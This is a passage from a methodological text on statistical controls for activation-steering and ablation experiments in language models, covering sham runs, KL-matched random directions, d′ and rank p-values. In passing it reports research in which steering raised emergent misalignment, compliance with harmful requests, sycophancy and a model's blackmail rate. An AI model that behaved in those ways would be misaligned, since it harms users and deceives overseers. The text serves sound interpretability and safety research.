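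Ablating a random direction barely changes the activation. In d dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and the activation averages 1/d, so with d = 4,096, ablation removes on average 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length. The removed component is typically 1/64, or 1.6%, of the activation's length. The remaining vector has 99.99% of the original length and has turned by less than one degree. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same input, and a null result is close to guaranteed.

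Activations vary more along a refusal direction than along a typical random direction because the refusal direction runs between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts. If half the activations come from each kind of prompt and the two means are a distance g apart, the variance along the refusal direction is at least g²/4. The variance along a random direction has no comparable lower bound.

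*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a typical null result of this kind. Ablating a fitted direction reduced a behaviour that the paper calls derailing from 21 of 50 answers to 9 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction "of equal norm" gave counts of 19 and 23. The paper points out that the random ablation still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, so it was not inert. But this is weak evidence of a comparable disturbance, since changing the batch size alone can alter a model's text. Ablating the fitted direction changed all 50 answers in both halves, so counting changed answers hardly distinguishes a large disturbance from a slight one.

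Removing several random directions at once doesn't make the control much stronger. A random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, k/d of the squared length of a d-dimensional activation, which is 0.08% for four dimensions out of 5,120. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions changed nothing. The paper's steering test has a better control because it changes the activations by the same amount as the persona intervention. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of equal length had no such effect.

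### What a fairer ablation control removes

One remedy is to subtract, at each token, a random vector as long as the component that the candidate loses. This equalises the size of the change to the activations, but it is no longer ablation. If the candidate carries 1/16 of the squared length, ablating it removes a component a quarter as long as the activation, which is 16 times the typical component along a random direction. Subtracting that much along the random direction would reverse its component and make it 15 times as large. This control therefore tests whether any change of this size has the effect, but not whether removing any direction does.

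With sparse-autoencoder features, researchers can match the control's length to the candidates' and still remove something the model was using. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of whether models' stated reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, picks control features at random from the same larger set as the candidate features. It adds them one by one until their combined vector is as long as the candidates', within a fixed tolerance, so the control may contain more or fewer features than the candidate set.

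For a single direction, the closest equivalent is a control that carries the same share of the activations' variance. Such a control is easy to build from principal components because activations are uncorrelated along them. If one component carries 4% of the variance and another 0.5%, a direction with 5/7 of its squared length along the first and 2/7 along the second carries 3%. Other mixtures and signs give as many 3% directions as the experiment needs.

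Before matching, a learned direction can carry much more of the variance than random directions do. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) measured these shares in five sets of representations. The learned direction carried between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. In every set, the learned direction carried more than any of the 500 random ones.

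Variance doesn't include the mean, but ablating a direction to zero also removes the mean along it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines directions that separate image activations from text activations. In one model, BAGEL, such a direction carried 47–58% of the activations' squared length in the relevant layers, mostly because the average activation pointed along it. With that average subtracted, the share was 0.43–3.16%, still 15 to 118 times that of a random direction. Ablating this direction mainly shifts every activation by a similar amount, and a control matched on variance alone would miss most of that shift. A researcher can either match controls on raw squared length, or match them on variance and set the component to its average instead of to zero.

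In the same paper, removing BAGEL's main axes of variation, from one axis up to 32, lowered accuracy on tasks unrelated to spatial reasoning by 56 to 74 points. The choice of control therefore matters, because removing directions that the model uses heavily can do severe general damage that a random ablation would not reveal. But a direction can matter even if it carries a small share of the squared length. In another model, Chameleon-7B, the direction carried only 0.14% of the squared length after mean subtraction, about five times the random level, yet ablating it lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points.

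### Matching the change in the outputs

KL matching equalises the effect on the model's output. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each possible next token, we take the natural logarithm of the original model's probability divided by the steered model's, then average the results, weighted by the original probabilities. Identical probabilities give zero. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 50–50 to 60–40, the divergence is 0.02, and if they change from 50–50 to 71–29, it is 0.1.

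Let κ be this divergence averaged over a set of neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. At c = 0 the outputs are identical and κ is zero. Since a divergence can't be negative, zero is its minimum, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. Its expansion in powers of c therefore has no linear term, and for small interventions the quadratic term dominates:

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

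F is the Fisher information, a d × d matrix. To compute it, we measure how fast the log-probability of a next token changes with each entry of the activation. The number in row i and column j of F is the product of the rates for entries i and j, averaged over the neutral prompts and over the tokens that the original model might produce. The quantity vᵀFv is therefore the average squared rate at which log-probabilities change as the activation moves along v, and it is large when the outputs are sensitive to that direction. *FishBack* (2026) uses a related measure to choose steering vectors and derives it from the model itself, whereas some other methods estimate the geometry from a sample of activations.

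The behaviour score s changes in proportion to c. If ∇s is the gradient, the list of rates at which s changes with each entry of the activation, then Δs ≈ c(v·∇s). Solving the first formula for c gives c = √(2κ/vᵀFv), and substituting this gives the version in Luo and colleagues:

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Fixing κ makes every direction change the neutral outputs by the same amount. The directions can still differ in v·∇s, the extent to which they point towards a higher score, which is what the experiment is meant to compare. Length matching instead fixes c and lets vᵀFv vary, so a control can do poorly merely because the outputs are insensitive to it.

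Suppose vᵀFv is 0.0125 for a candidate direction and a quarter of that for a random direction. Suppose also that v·∇s is 0.5 for the candidate and 0.05 for the random direction.

| Direction | Strength c | Divergence κ | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 4 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Random, same length | 4 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Random, same divergence | 8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The candidate appears ten times as effective as the random direction when the two are matched on length, but five times as effective when matched on divergence. Half of the apparent advantage therefore came from unequal disturbance.

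### Setting the strength without seeing the outcome

Luo and colleagues search for each direction's strength using only the neutral prompts, not the behaviour scores. They find one value of c that gives too little divergence and one that gives too much, then narrow the interval until κ is between 0.09 and 0.11. The quadratic formula gives a good first guess. For example, if c = 4 gives a divergence of 0.025, then c = 8 should give about 0.1. The candidate and all the controls go through the same search. The researchers recorded a digital fingerprint of every direction before they opened the results of the main test.

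Setting strength separately from the refusal results matters because strength strongly affects them. A researcher who adjusts the candidate's strength until refusals fall sharply, but leaves the controls at their first setting, has given the candidate more attempts than the controls. Choosing the controls' strength by their refusal rates would be no better, since she could then make them look as weak or as strong as she liked.

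Raj fixes the candidate's strength first, then matches the controls to it. For each behaviour, the neutral set is 48 prompts, eight from each of the six other behaviours in the study. The search keeps the sign of the candidate's strength and accepts a control whose divergence is within 10% of the candidate's. It never uses the prompts on which Raj later tests the behaviour.

If the researcher in the invented experiment matched her random directions to the candidate in the same way, using neutral requests, the 16-point gap between them is not due to a difference in how much they disturb the model's answers to ordinary requests.

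### Limits of the match

Controls that match the tested direction's strength on neutral prompts may not match it on the test prompts. A refusal direction might hardly affect answers about recipes but greatly change answers to harmful requests. Controls matched to it on recipes would then be weak on the harmful requests too. Using neutral prompts that resemble the test prompts in length, format and tone reduces this risk but can't remove it, because neutral prompts must not elicit the behaviour under study.

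The number of tokens compared also matters. Luo and colleagues compare outputs over 16 tokens and Raj over one, so neither match covers damage that appears later in an answer. Such damage occurred in Raj's free-text tests, where 12 steered answers, all from Llama 3.1, had not finished after 4,096 tokens.

A match also holds only at the chosen strength. Luo and colleagues confirmed in 12 fits that divergence grows roughly with the square of c, but the second formula requires the change in score per unit of √κ to be constant, and it was not. A candidate that beats its controls at κ = 0.1 might not beat them at κ = 1, where both approximations may no longer hold.

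Small mismatches in strength matter when the candidate's effect is close to the controls'. Because the divergence κ grows with the square of the strength c, a 10% tolerance in divergence allows an error of about 5% in strength, and so about 5% in the effect. An error of that size doesn't matter for the isotropic directions of Luo and colleagues, whose effects fell far short of the candidate's. But the 95th percentile of the effects of their label-shuffled directions was within 3% of the candidate's effect, so a tighter match could have changed how many of those directions beat the candidate.

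The search finds no acceptable strength for some directions. Raj's search succeeded for at least 99% of the controls in three models, but for only 82% in Mistral 7B. The failed directions are unlikely to be a random sample, since a direction might fail because the outputs barely respond to it or because they change abruptly. Leaving these directions out therefore alters the null distribution, so a paper should report how many failed and whether their divergence was too low or too high.

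## Measuring how much a meaningless intervention changes

Once the controls have the same strength as the candidate, researchers can use them to measure the sham floor, which is how much the score changes, and how widely those changes vary, without a meaningful intervention. Sham runs, such as the fresh run in the invented experiment, show the variation that comes from sampling, hardware and the judge. Runs with control directions include that variation plus the model's response to being disturbed.

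### Repeating the experiment without an intervention

A sham run uses the same prompts, settings and steering code as the candidate's run, but with the steering strength set to zero. This leaves the activations unchanged but still runs the steering code, so it can reveal bugs in that code as well as ordinary noise. One sham run gives a baseline, and repeating it shows how much that baseline varies on its own.

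Researchers can find where the change comes from by repeating only part of the procedure. If they score the same answers twice, any difference in the scores comes from the judge. If they generate the answers twice with the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), any difference in the text comes from hardware or software. Generating answers with new seeds adds the variation from sampling.

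In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the researchers steered a model as it wrote stories, and a second model, the judge, marked and classified the main events in each story. To check the judge, they had it read the same 30 stories three times. On average, two readings agreed on the exact passage for about 71% of the events, and on a largely overlapping passage for about 84%. Since the stories didn't change, every disagreement came from the judge.

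The same experiment also contains, in effect, accidental sham runs. The researchers generated 100 unsteered stories alongside each steering strength, using the same 100 seeds each time, so the sets should have been identical. But the average story was 1,218 tokens long in one set, 1,206 in another and 1,202 in a third. Limited numerical precision is a likely cause. The averages differ by little more than 1%, though individual stories may have changed far more.

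### Hits, false alarms and d′

Sham runs are essential when a model can get a high score by habitually favoring one answer. Ferrara tested whether eight models could detect changes to their activations. In each altered run, Ferrara changed the activations at one layer and asked the model whether its computation had changed. The paired sham run used the same test item and question but left the activations unaltered. In one set of runs, Mistral-7B answered yes in 94.9% of its usable answers after an alteration and in 89.5% of those in the sham runs, so the first figure alone would have overstated its ability to detect alterations.

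The share of altered runs in which the model says yes is the hit rate, H. The share of sham runs in which it says yes is the false-alarm rate, F. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines them into one measure of how well the model tells the two kinds of run apart:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

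The formula assumes that the model has internal evidence of an alteration, and that the strength of this evidence varies from run to run along a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 in sham runs and on d′ in altered runs. It also assumes that the model outputs "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold t. Then F = Φ(−t) and H = Φ(d′ − t), where Φ is the share of the sham curve below a given position. Applying Φ⁻¹ gives −t and d′ − t, and subtracting the first from the second leaves d′. A lower threshold therefore makes the model output "yes" more often in both kinds of run without changing d′.

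Here are three invented models, each with 100 altered runs and 100 sham runs:

| Model's habit | Yes in altered runs | Yes in sham runs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often says yes | 80 | 60 | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 |
| Rarely says yes | 30 | 5 | −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12 |
| Always says yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The model that rarely says yes misses most alterations, yet it distinguishes altered runs from sham runs better than the other two.

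The formula breaks down at rates of 0% and 100%, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite, so for N runs Ferrara replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N). As a check on the method, Ferrara trained one model to report alterations, and it did so in all 100 altered runs and none of the 100 sham runs. The corrected rates are 0.995 and 0.005, which give a d′ of 5.15, the highest value that 100 runs of each kind can produce. The model's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, since that would be consistent with no false alarms in 100 sham runs.

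The correction can also make a trivial difference look like an effect. When Ferrara altered sparse-autoencoder features, d′ was 0.232 over 192 pairs of runs. The model would produce the same d′ if it said yes in one of the 192 altered runs and none of the 192 sham runs, because H would be 1/192 and the corrected F would be 1/384.

Ferrara therefore also reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting half. The AUROC for those features was 0.5026, where 0.5 is chance.

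None of the eight models could reliably tell altered runs from sham runs. Detection seemed possible in some small samples, but the effect did not hold up in larger ones. Mistral-7B's d′ was 0.370 over 74 pairs but only 0.022 over 3,646. In the largest set, 11,216 pairs from two models, the AUROC was 0.5007. Ferrara also ruled out any advantage above 0.15 percentage points. This limit is more useful than reporting only that the difference was not significant, because a small experiment could find no significant difference even if the effect were large.

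### What disturbance adds

Sham runs can't show how a model reacts to being disturbed. In Ferrara's experiment, GLM-4-9B reported a change in 4.5% of sham runs, 6.7% of runs with the intended alteration and 38.0% of runs with a random direction. A researcher who had tested that random direction as her candidate and compared it only with sham runs would have found an apparently strong effect. The comparison is imperfect because the random direction, which Ferrara matched on length for this model, may have disturbed the outputs more than the intended alteration did. But the same pattern appeared in seven of the eight models.

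The floor depends on how specific the outcome is. In *Many Are My Names*, the researchers steered Gemma-3-4B along sparse-autoencoder features and generated 72 answers for each feature. A judge model compared these with unsteered answers, described the most coherent change it could find, and marked the answers that showed it. The 72 answers formed six groups of 12, by prompt type and steering sign. A feature passed if the judge marked at least 10 answers in each of at least two groups.

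The researchers then put 50 isotropic random directions per layer through the same steering test.

| Result | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed the gate | 36 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Of these, made the prose more literary | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Of the selected features, made the prose more literary | 25% | 16% | 15% |
| Random directions that brought out the assistant persona | 0 | 0 | 0 |
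| Selected features that brought out the assistant persona | 8 of 108 | 5 of 225 | 2 of 196 |

The gate was easy to pass, probably because the steering was strong and the judge chose what to look for after reading the answers. A consistent change of mood was enough to pass, and some random directions made the text "melancholic" or "soft". Passing therefore shows that a direction changes the answers consistently, which many meaningless directions also do.

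The more specific outcomes separate features from random directions better, though not equally well. If the random directions that passed had made the prose more literary as often as the features did, about 17 of them would have done so, but only one did. For the assistant persona, the same calculation gives 2.7 expected cases at layer 9, 0.7 at layer 17 and 0.2 at layer 22, and there were no cases at any of these layers. This is some evidence of a difference between features and random directions at layer 9, but almost no evidence at the two deeper layers, where the effect was so rare among the features that 50 random directions would probably have produced no cases even at the same rate.

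A meaningless intervention can also shift the score in one direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* measured the share of a story's events that change the relationships between characters. The researchers steered towards and away from a candidate direction for such social events, with 100 stories per condition, and used one random direction as a control. All figures in the table are changes in percentage points.

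| Strength | Random direction, against no steering | Towards social events, against no steering | Towards social events, against random | Away from social events, against no steering | Away from social events, against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.6 | +6.7 | −13.7 | −10.6 |
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | +23.7 | −24.4 | −17.8 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | +33.9 | −32.7 | −24.9 |

The random direction lowered the score, so comparing the candidate with it makes steering towards social events look stronger and steering away from them look weaker. This can change whether a result is significant. At strength 8, steering towards social events had a p-value of .153 against no steering and .0063 against the random direction. The second comparison counts the drop caused by that one random direction as part of the candidate's effect.

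Other experiments have found that meaningless interventions do have some effect. In Luo and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the effect of the isotropic directions averaged 26.5% of the candidate's. Random steering has also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to a few percent on average.

### Using the same prompts, scoring and exclusions

A floor applies only to the procedure used to measure it. Some prompts switch from refusal to compliance much more easily than others, so researchers need to measure the floor on the prompts they selected for the experiment, not on a general sample.

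The judge should also treat every condition alike. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the judge didn't know which stories the researchers had steered. In *Many Are My Names*, it knew which answers were steered and was asked to find a change in them, which may lead a judge to find patterns in noise. One way to measure this would be to give it unsteered answers labelled as steered and count how often they pass the gate. Without such a sham test, we can't tell how many of the 36, 30 and 20 random directions passed because they disturbed the model and how many because the judge was looking for a pattern.

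Rules for discarding answers can create a difference even when researchers apply them uniformly. In a set of runs on three models, Ferrara could not read the model's answer in 11.1% of sham runs, 14.1% of runs with a random direction and 14.4% of altered runs. Dropping these answers removes a larger share of altered runs than of sham runs, and the remaining runs may no longer be comparable. d′ was 0.022 when Ferrara dropped the unreadable answers and −0.061 when Ferrara counted them as reporting no change. The sign depended on the rule, so neither figure is evidence that the models could or could not detect anything.

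Keeping unreadable answers in the analysis can distort the result. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave unreadable answers in more than 80% of runs. Its d′ was zero over the ten pairs in which both answers were readable, but rose to 0.83 when Ferrara included the remaining pairs, because the failures were unevenly divided between altered and sham runs. The score then mostly measured which answers the software could read. Researchers should report the failure rate for every condition and check whether the conclusion holds both with and without the unreadable answers.

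The same problem affects refusal experiments. Suppose that, in the invented experiment, 10 of the 100 answers under the candidate were gibberish, while none of the answers under the random directions were. If gibberish counts as a non-refusal, the candidate's refusal rate is 62%, 16 points below the random directions' average. If the researcher drops the gibberish, the rate is 62 out of 90, or 69%, and the gap shrinks to 9 points.

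### Subtracting the average and comparing with the spread

In the invented experiment, the candidate's effect is 20 points and the average control effect is 4, so we estimate that the candidate's effect is 16 points larger than a typical random direction's. This difference doesn't show how many random directions would match the candidate, since some have effects much larger than the average.

How often a random direction would match the candidate depends on how much the refusal rates vary across random directions. Their standard deviation is 5 points, so the candidate's rate, 16 points below their average, is 3.2 standard deviations away. If the rates follow a bell curve that far out, about one random direction in 1,500 would lower refusals at least as much. If the standard deviation were 15 points, about one in seven would.

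A very small p-value can hide this difference. *Many Are My Names* measured how far certain features moved the activations along an axis from the assistant persona towards role-play. A feature that points partly along the axis will move them for that reason alone. To correct for this, the paper ran 40 randomly chosen features, fitted a line predicting the movement from a feature's cosine with the axis, and subtracted the prediction. It then tested whether the remainder differed from zero across 40 prompts. For the features that favoured role-play, the p-value was below one in a million in most of the later layers.

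The researchers also divided the remainder by the spread of the random features around the line. Even at the layer where each feature did best, the results ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations. If the random features followed a bell curve, about 16% would lie at least 1.0 standard deviation beyond the line in that direction, and about one in 9,000 would lie at least 3.7 beyond it. The tiny p-values show that a feature differs consistently from the average control across prompts. But a random feature can also differ consistently from that average, and many would probably pass the same test. Adding prompts would shrink the p-values further without making the features more unusual.

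The average can even be zero while the spread is large. To find out whether the activations contained evidence that the models failed to report, Ferrara trained a simple classifier to recognise altered activations in Qwen2.5-7B. It was right 95.8% of the time on new data, 45.8 points better than chance. Ferrara then shuffled the labels and retrained it 200 times. The retrained classifiers were on average 0.5 points worse than chance, so subtracting their average would hardly change the result. Yet their accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and one in twenty beat chance by 12.5 points or more. The real classifier was far beyond that range, but one that beat chance by 10 points would have fallen within it, and subtracting the average would not have revealed this.

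A single control direction can't show how much the effect varies between random directions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* found that the candidate differed from its one random direction at strengths 16 and 32 (p < .001 at both), and the 100 stories per condition make that comparison precise. But another random direction might have moved the score by 2 points or by 15, and generating more stories with the first one wouldn't reveal that. The researchers call their control limited for this reason.

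Subtraction also assumes that the candidate and the controls cause the same general disturbance. The story experiment allows a rough check. The part of the candidate's effect that doesn't depend on the sign was −3.6 points at strength 16 and −3.3 at strength 32, about half the random direction's effect. Subtracting the random direction's whole effect may therefore overcorrect for disturbance. Alternatively, some of that effect may be specific to the random direction used. The researchers steered along it with only one sign, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Running each random direction with both signs would separate the two.

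## Deciding how many control directions to run

An experiment needs several random directions because one can't show how widely their effects vary. The number depends on the claim. Three may be enough to claim that the candidate direction has a larger effect than the average random direction. To claim with 95% confidence that it has a larger effect than 95% of all random directions, researchers need at least 59, and the candidate's effect must exceed all of theirs.

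In the invented experiment, random directions left the refusal rate at 78% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If those figures came from three directions and the rates follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the average over all random directions runs from 66% to 90%. The candidate's 62% lies outside it, so the researcher can claim that the candidate lowers refusals more than the average random direction does. But the interval includes the 82% of the fresh run, so she can't conclude that random directions lower refusals. With 20 directions and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from 76% to 80% and exclude 82%.

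These intervals concern only the average. Researchers usually want to claim that few or no control directions would have had the same effect as the candidate. Supporting that claim requires either many more controls or an extra assumption.

### The rank p-value

Suppose a researcher measures the effects of one candidate direction and K control directions. If the candidate is no different from a control, its effect is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1. It is therefore the largest with probability 1/(K + 1), and among the r largest with probability r/(K + 1).

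Say that a control matches the candidate if it does at least as well. If b controls match it, the candidate ranks no worse than b + 1, and the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(K + 1)

If two of 19 controls match the candidate, p is 3/20, or .15. Counting ties as matches can make the p-value too large but never too small.

With K control directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), which occurs when no control matches the candidate's effect. A larger effect or more prompts can't lower this minimum.

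| Controls (K) | Smallest p-value | Matches allowed at p ≤ .05 | Matches allowed at p ≤ .01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .5 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 3 | .25 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 5 | .167 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 19 | .05 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 99 | .01 | 4 | 0 |
| 299 | .0033 | 14 | 2 |
| 999 | .001 | 49 | 9 |

Nineteen is the smallest number of control directions that can give a p-value of .05, but the candidate must then outperform every one of them. A candidate that outperforms 98% of all control directions will outperform 19 randomly chosen ones only 68% of the time (.98¹⁹). With 99 controls, the same candidate will reach .05 about 95% of the time, because up to four controls can outperform it.

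Some software divides b by K instead, so it returns a p-value of zero when no control matches the candidate. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, explain why this is wrong for permutation tests, in which the controls come from reshuffled labels. If a researcher tried every possible reshuffling, one would be the original labelling, which matches itself, so the share of matches could not be zero. Trying only some reshufflings can't justify a smaller p-value.

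Dividing by K understates the p-value by about 1/K, which matters most when K is small. With 20 controls, b/K is at most .05 when zero or one control matches the candidate. If the candidate is no different from the controls, this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, so the test produces nearly twice as many false positives as it should. With three controls and a candidate no different from them, the reported p-value would be zero a quarter of the time. Phipson and Smyth are most concerned about multiple-testing corrections, because a p-value of zero stays zero whatever the correction multiplies it by.

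*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that (b + 1)/(K + 1) is exact when no two of the sampled permutations are equivalent and none is equivalent to the original labelling. Repeats are a concern only in small data sets. Five pairs of texts allow 2⁵ = 32 ways of choosing the signs, so the test can't give a p-value below 1/32, or .031, even with a thousand shuffles. A p-value below .01 requires at least seven pairs, which allow 128 ways. With 64 pairs there are more than 10¹⁹ ways, so repeats almost never occur.

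### What the p-value assumes

The rank p-value assumes exchangeability: under the null hypothesis, swapping the candidate with any control would not change the joint distribution of their scores. The researcher therefore has to give the controls the same strength, prompts, scoring and number of attempts as the candidate. If the researcher picks the best of ten layers for the candidate but runs each control at only one layer, the candidate and controls aren't exchangeable.

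When the control directions come from shuffled labels, the null hypothesis could be true, since the labels might have no bearing on the behaviour. But a researcher who uses isotropic directions already knows the null is false, because she computed the candidate from activations instead of drawing it at random. In that case, a small p-value means only that few random directions do as well as the candidate.

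The p-value above is also one-sided, because it counts only controls that move the score the same way as the candidate. This is appropriate if the researcher predicted whether the score would rise or fall. If she would have reported a change either way, she should double the p-value, and she then needs at least 39 controls to reach .05.

### Beating 95% of all control directions

A researcher can avoid treating the candidate as a random draw by asking instead what share of all possible controls would match it. Let q be the effect that 95% of control directions stay below. A randomly drawn control stays below q with probability .95, and K independent controls all stay below it with probability .95ᴷ. The largest of the K therefore reaches or exceeds q with probability

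1 − 0.95ᴷ

The probability that at least one of K random controls falls in the top 5% of the control distribution is 1 − 0.95ᴷ. It is 14% for three controls, 23% for five and 62% for 19, and it first reaches 95% at 59. A researcher whose candidate beats all 59 controls can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that it beats at least 95% of the control directions she could have drawn. To make the same claim about 99% of directions, she needs 299 controls, the smallest K for which 1 − 0.99ᴷ reaches 95%.

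Nineteen controls are enough for a p-value of .05, but not to show that a candidate direction's effect reaches the 95th percentile of control directions. On average, 5% of all control directions have a larger effect than the largest of 19. But 38% of sets of 19 contain no direction from the top 5%, and a candidate could beat such a set without reaching the 95th percentile. The p-value averages over all the sets the researcher might have drawn, while the coverage rule limits the chance of drawing one of these weak sets.

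The rule can also allow for matches if the researcher decides how many before she starts. If she allows one match, she needs 93 controls, because the second largest of 93 has a 95% chance of reaching the 95th percentile. If she allows two, she needs 124.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the share of control directions that might match the candidate when none of those tested did. If a share f of all control directions matches it, K independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)ᴷ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit of f = 1 − .05^(1/K), which is close to 3/K when K is large.

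| Controls, none matching the candidate | Share of all controls that might still match it (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a candidate beats all five random directions tested, nearly half of all random directions could still be as good as the candidate. With the 320 isotropic directions that Luo and colleagues ran, the upper limit on that share falls to 0.9%.

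If the rates in the invented experiment follow a bell curve, about one random direction in 1,500 would match the candidate. The candidate would then beat all of 59 controls 96% of the time and all of 299 controls 82% of the time. Since even a candidate this strong would fail the stricter test nearly one time in five, a researcher who wants to make claims about the 99th percentile would be better off running more than 299 controls and allowing one or two of them to match the candidate.

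Each control must be an independent draw. Thirty random directions run with both signs give 60 effects but only 30 independent controls, because the effect of steering against a direction is partly predictable from the effect of steering along it. Rerunning the same direction with a new random seed doesn't add a control either.

### Using the spread of a few controls

Both methods so far use the order of the effects but ignore the distances between them. If the refusal rate is 77%, 78% and 79% under three controls and 20% under the candidate, the rank p-value is still .25, though few people would attribute the result to chance. A researcher can use the distances by assuming that the controls' effects are normally distributed.

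Suppose the effects of random directions have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The researcher knows neither, so she estimates them with the mean m and standard deviation s of her K controls. If the candidate's effect is just another draw from the same distribution, it has variance σ², and m has variance σ²/K. The two are independent, so the difference between them has variance σ²(1 + 1/K).

The typical distance is therefore σ√(1 + 1/K). Because she has only s in place of σ, the ratio of the actual distance to s√(1 + 1/K) follows Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This resembles the bell curve but has more extreme values, especially when K is small. The candidate stands out at the two-sided 5% level if it lies more than

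t · s · √(1 + 1/K)

from the controls' mean, where t is the value that the t distribution exceeds in either direction 5% of the time. Statisticians call the range inside this limit a prediction interval.

For three controls, t is 4.30 and √(1 + 1/3) is 1.15, so the candidate must lie 4.97 standard deviations from the mean. The invented candidate lies 16 points, or 3.2 standard deviations, from the mean. The table shows whether that distance would be enough if the standard deviation of 5 points had come from different numbers of controls.

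| Controls | Standard deviations required | Points required | Result for a 16-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.97 | 24.8 | fails |
| 5 | 3.04 | 15.2 | barely passes |
| 10 | 2.37 | 11.9 | passes |
| 20 | 2.14 | 10.7 | passes |

The p-value is .11 with three controls and .043 with five. With three controls, the candidate would fail even a one-sided test, which requires 3.37 standard deviations. With two controls, a two-sided test requires 15.6 standard deviations, and with one control, the standard deviation can't be calculated.

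The requirement is so high for three controls because three values give only a rough estimate of how widely the effects spread. If three controls have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 2.6 to 31 points. With the same standard deviation, it runs from 3.0 to 14 for five controls and from 3.8 to 7.3 for 20. Going from three controls to five lowers the requirement the most, while going from ten to 20 lowers it only slightly.

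A confidence interval for the average, like the one at the start of this section, is narrower than a prediction interval for a single control. With three controls, a candidate has to lie 12.4 points from the mean to differ clearly from the average control, but 24.8 points to differ clearly from an individual one. Testing a candidate against the average of three random directions therefore doesn't establish that individual random directions lack the effect, which is a claim that requires the wider interval.

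### When the bell curve fails

The prediction interval can be badly wrong if the effects have heavy tails (extreme effects are more common than under a bell curve). Suppose that nine in ten random directions leave the refusal rate at around 78%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that one in ten lowers it to 50%. Five random draws will include none of the strong directions 59% of the time (.9⁵). In that case, the researcher calculates a standard deviation of about 5 points and her candidate, at 62%, passes the test, even though 10% of all random directions lower refusals more than it does.

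With 59 controls, she would have only a 0.2% chance of drawing no strong directions, and drawing even one is enough to fail the candidate under the coverage rule. Rank-based methods need more controls because they assume nothing about the part of the distribution that a small sample doesn't reach.

If one of five controls is a strong direction, it inflates the standard deviation. Four controls at 78% and one at 50% have a mean of 72.4% and a standard deviation of 12.5 points, which puts the candidate less than one standard deviation from the mean. Whether the candidate passes then depends mostly on whether the draw happened to include a strong direction.

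Five control effects are too few to reveal a heavy tail, so a researcher who runs only five has to assume a bell curve without being able to check it. The shelf direction that apparently shifted GLM-5's blackmail rate may have been one of the rare strong directions in such a tail. A researcher who can run 20 or more controls should plot their effects before using the formula.

Refusal rates cause another problem near 0% and 100%. If the average rate under random directions is 97%, a single direction's rate can be at most 3 points above the average but up to 97 points below it, so a symmetrical curve fits the rates poorly. Converting each rate p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes these limits, but it doesn't help with rare strong directions and is undefined at exactly 0% or 100%.

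### Paying for several tests

Each additional test raises the chance of at least one false positive. With three independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is 14% when every null hypothesis is true. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so with three tests of K controls each, the smallest adjusted p-value can't be below 3/(K + 1).

A researcher who compares her candidate direction with three families of controls at an overall threshold of 1% can't get a significant result with 100 controls per family, because the smallest possible p-value, corrected for three tests, is 3/101, or about .030. She needs at least 299 per family, which lowers that minimum to .01. Luo and colleagues ran 320 per family, which is enough. In general, m tests at an overall threshold α need at least m/α − 1 controls each.

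| Tests | Controls per test at 5% | Controls per test at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 99 |
| 3 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 199 | 999 |
| 30 | 599 | 2,999 |

The numbers 59 and 299 also appeared in the coverage rule, but only by coincidence. That rule requires about ln(20)/.05 controls for the 95th percentile, and ln(20) is almost exactly 3.

The number of tests includes every comparison the researcher would have reported as a success, including those that use a different control family, behaviour, model or score. Testing 30 layers and reporting the best one therefore counts as 30 tests.

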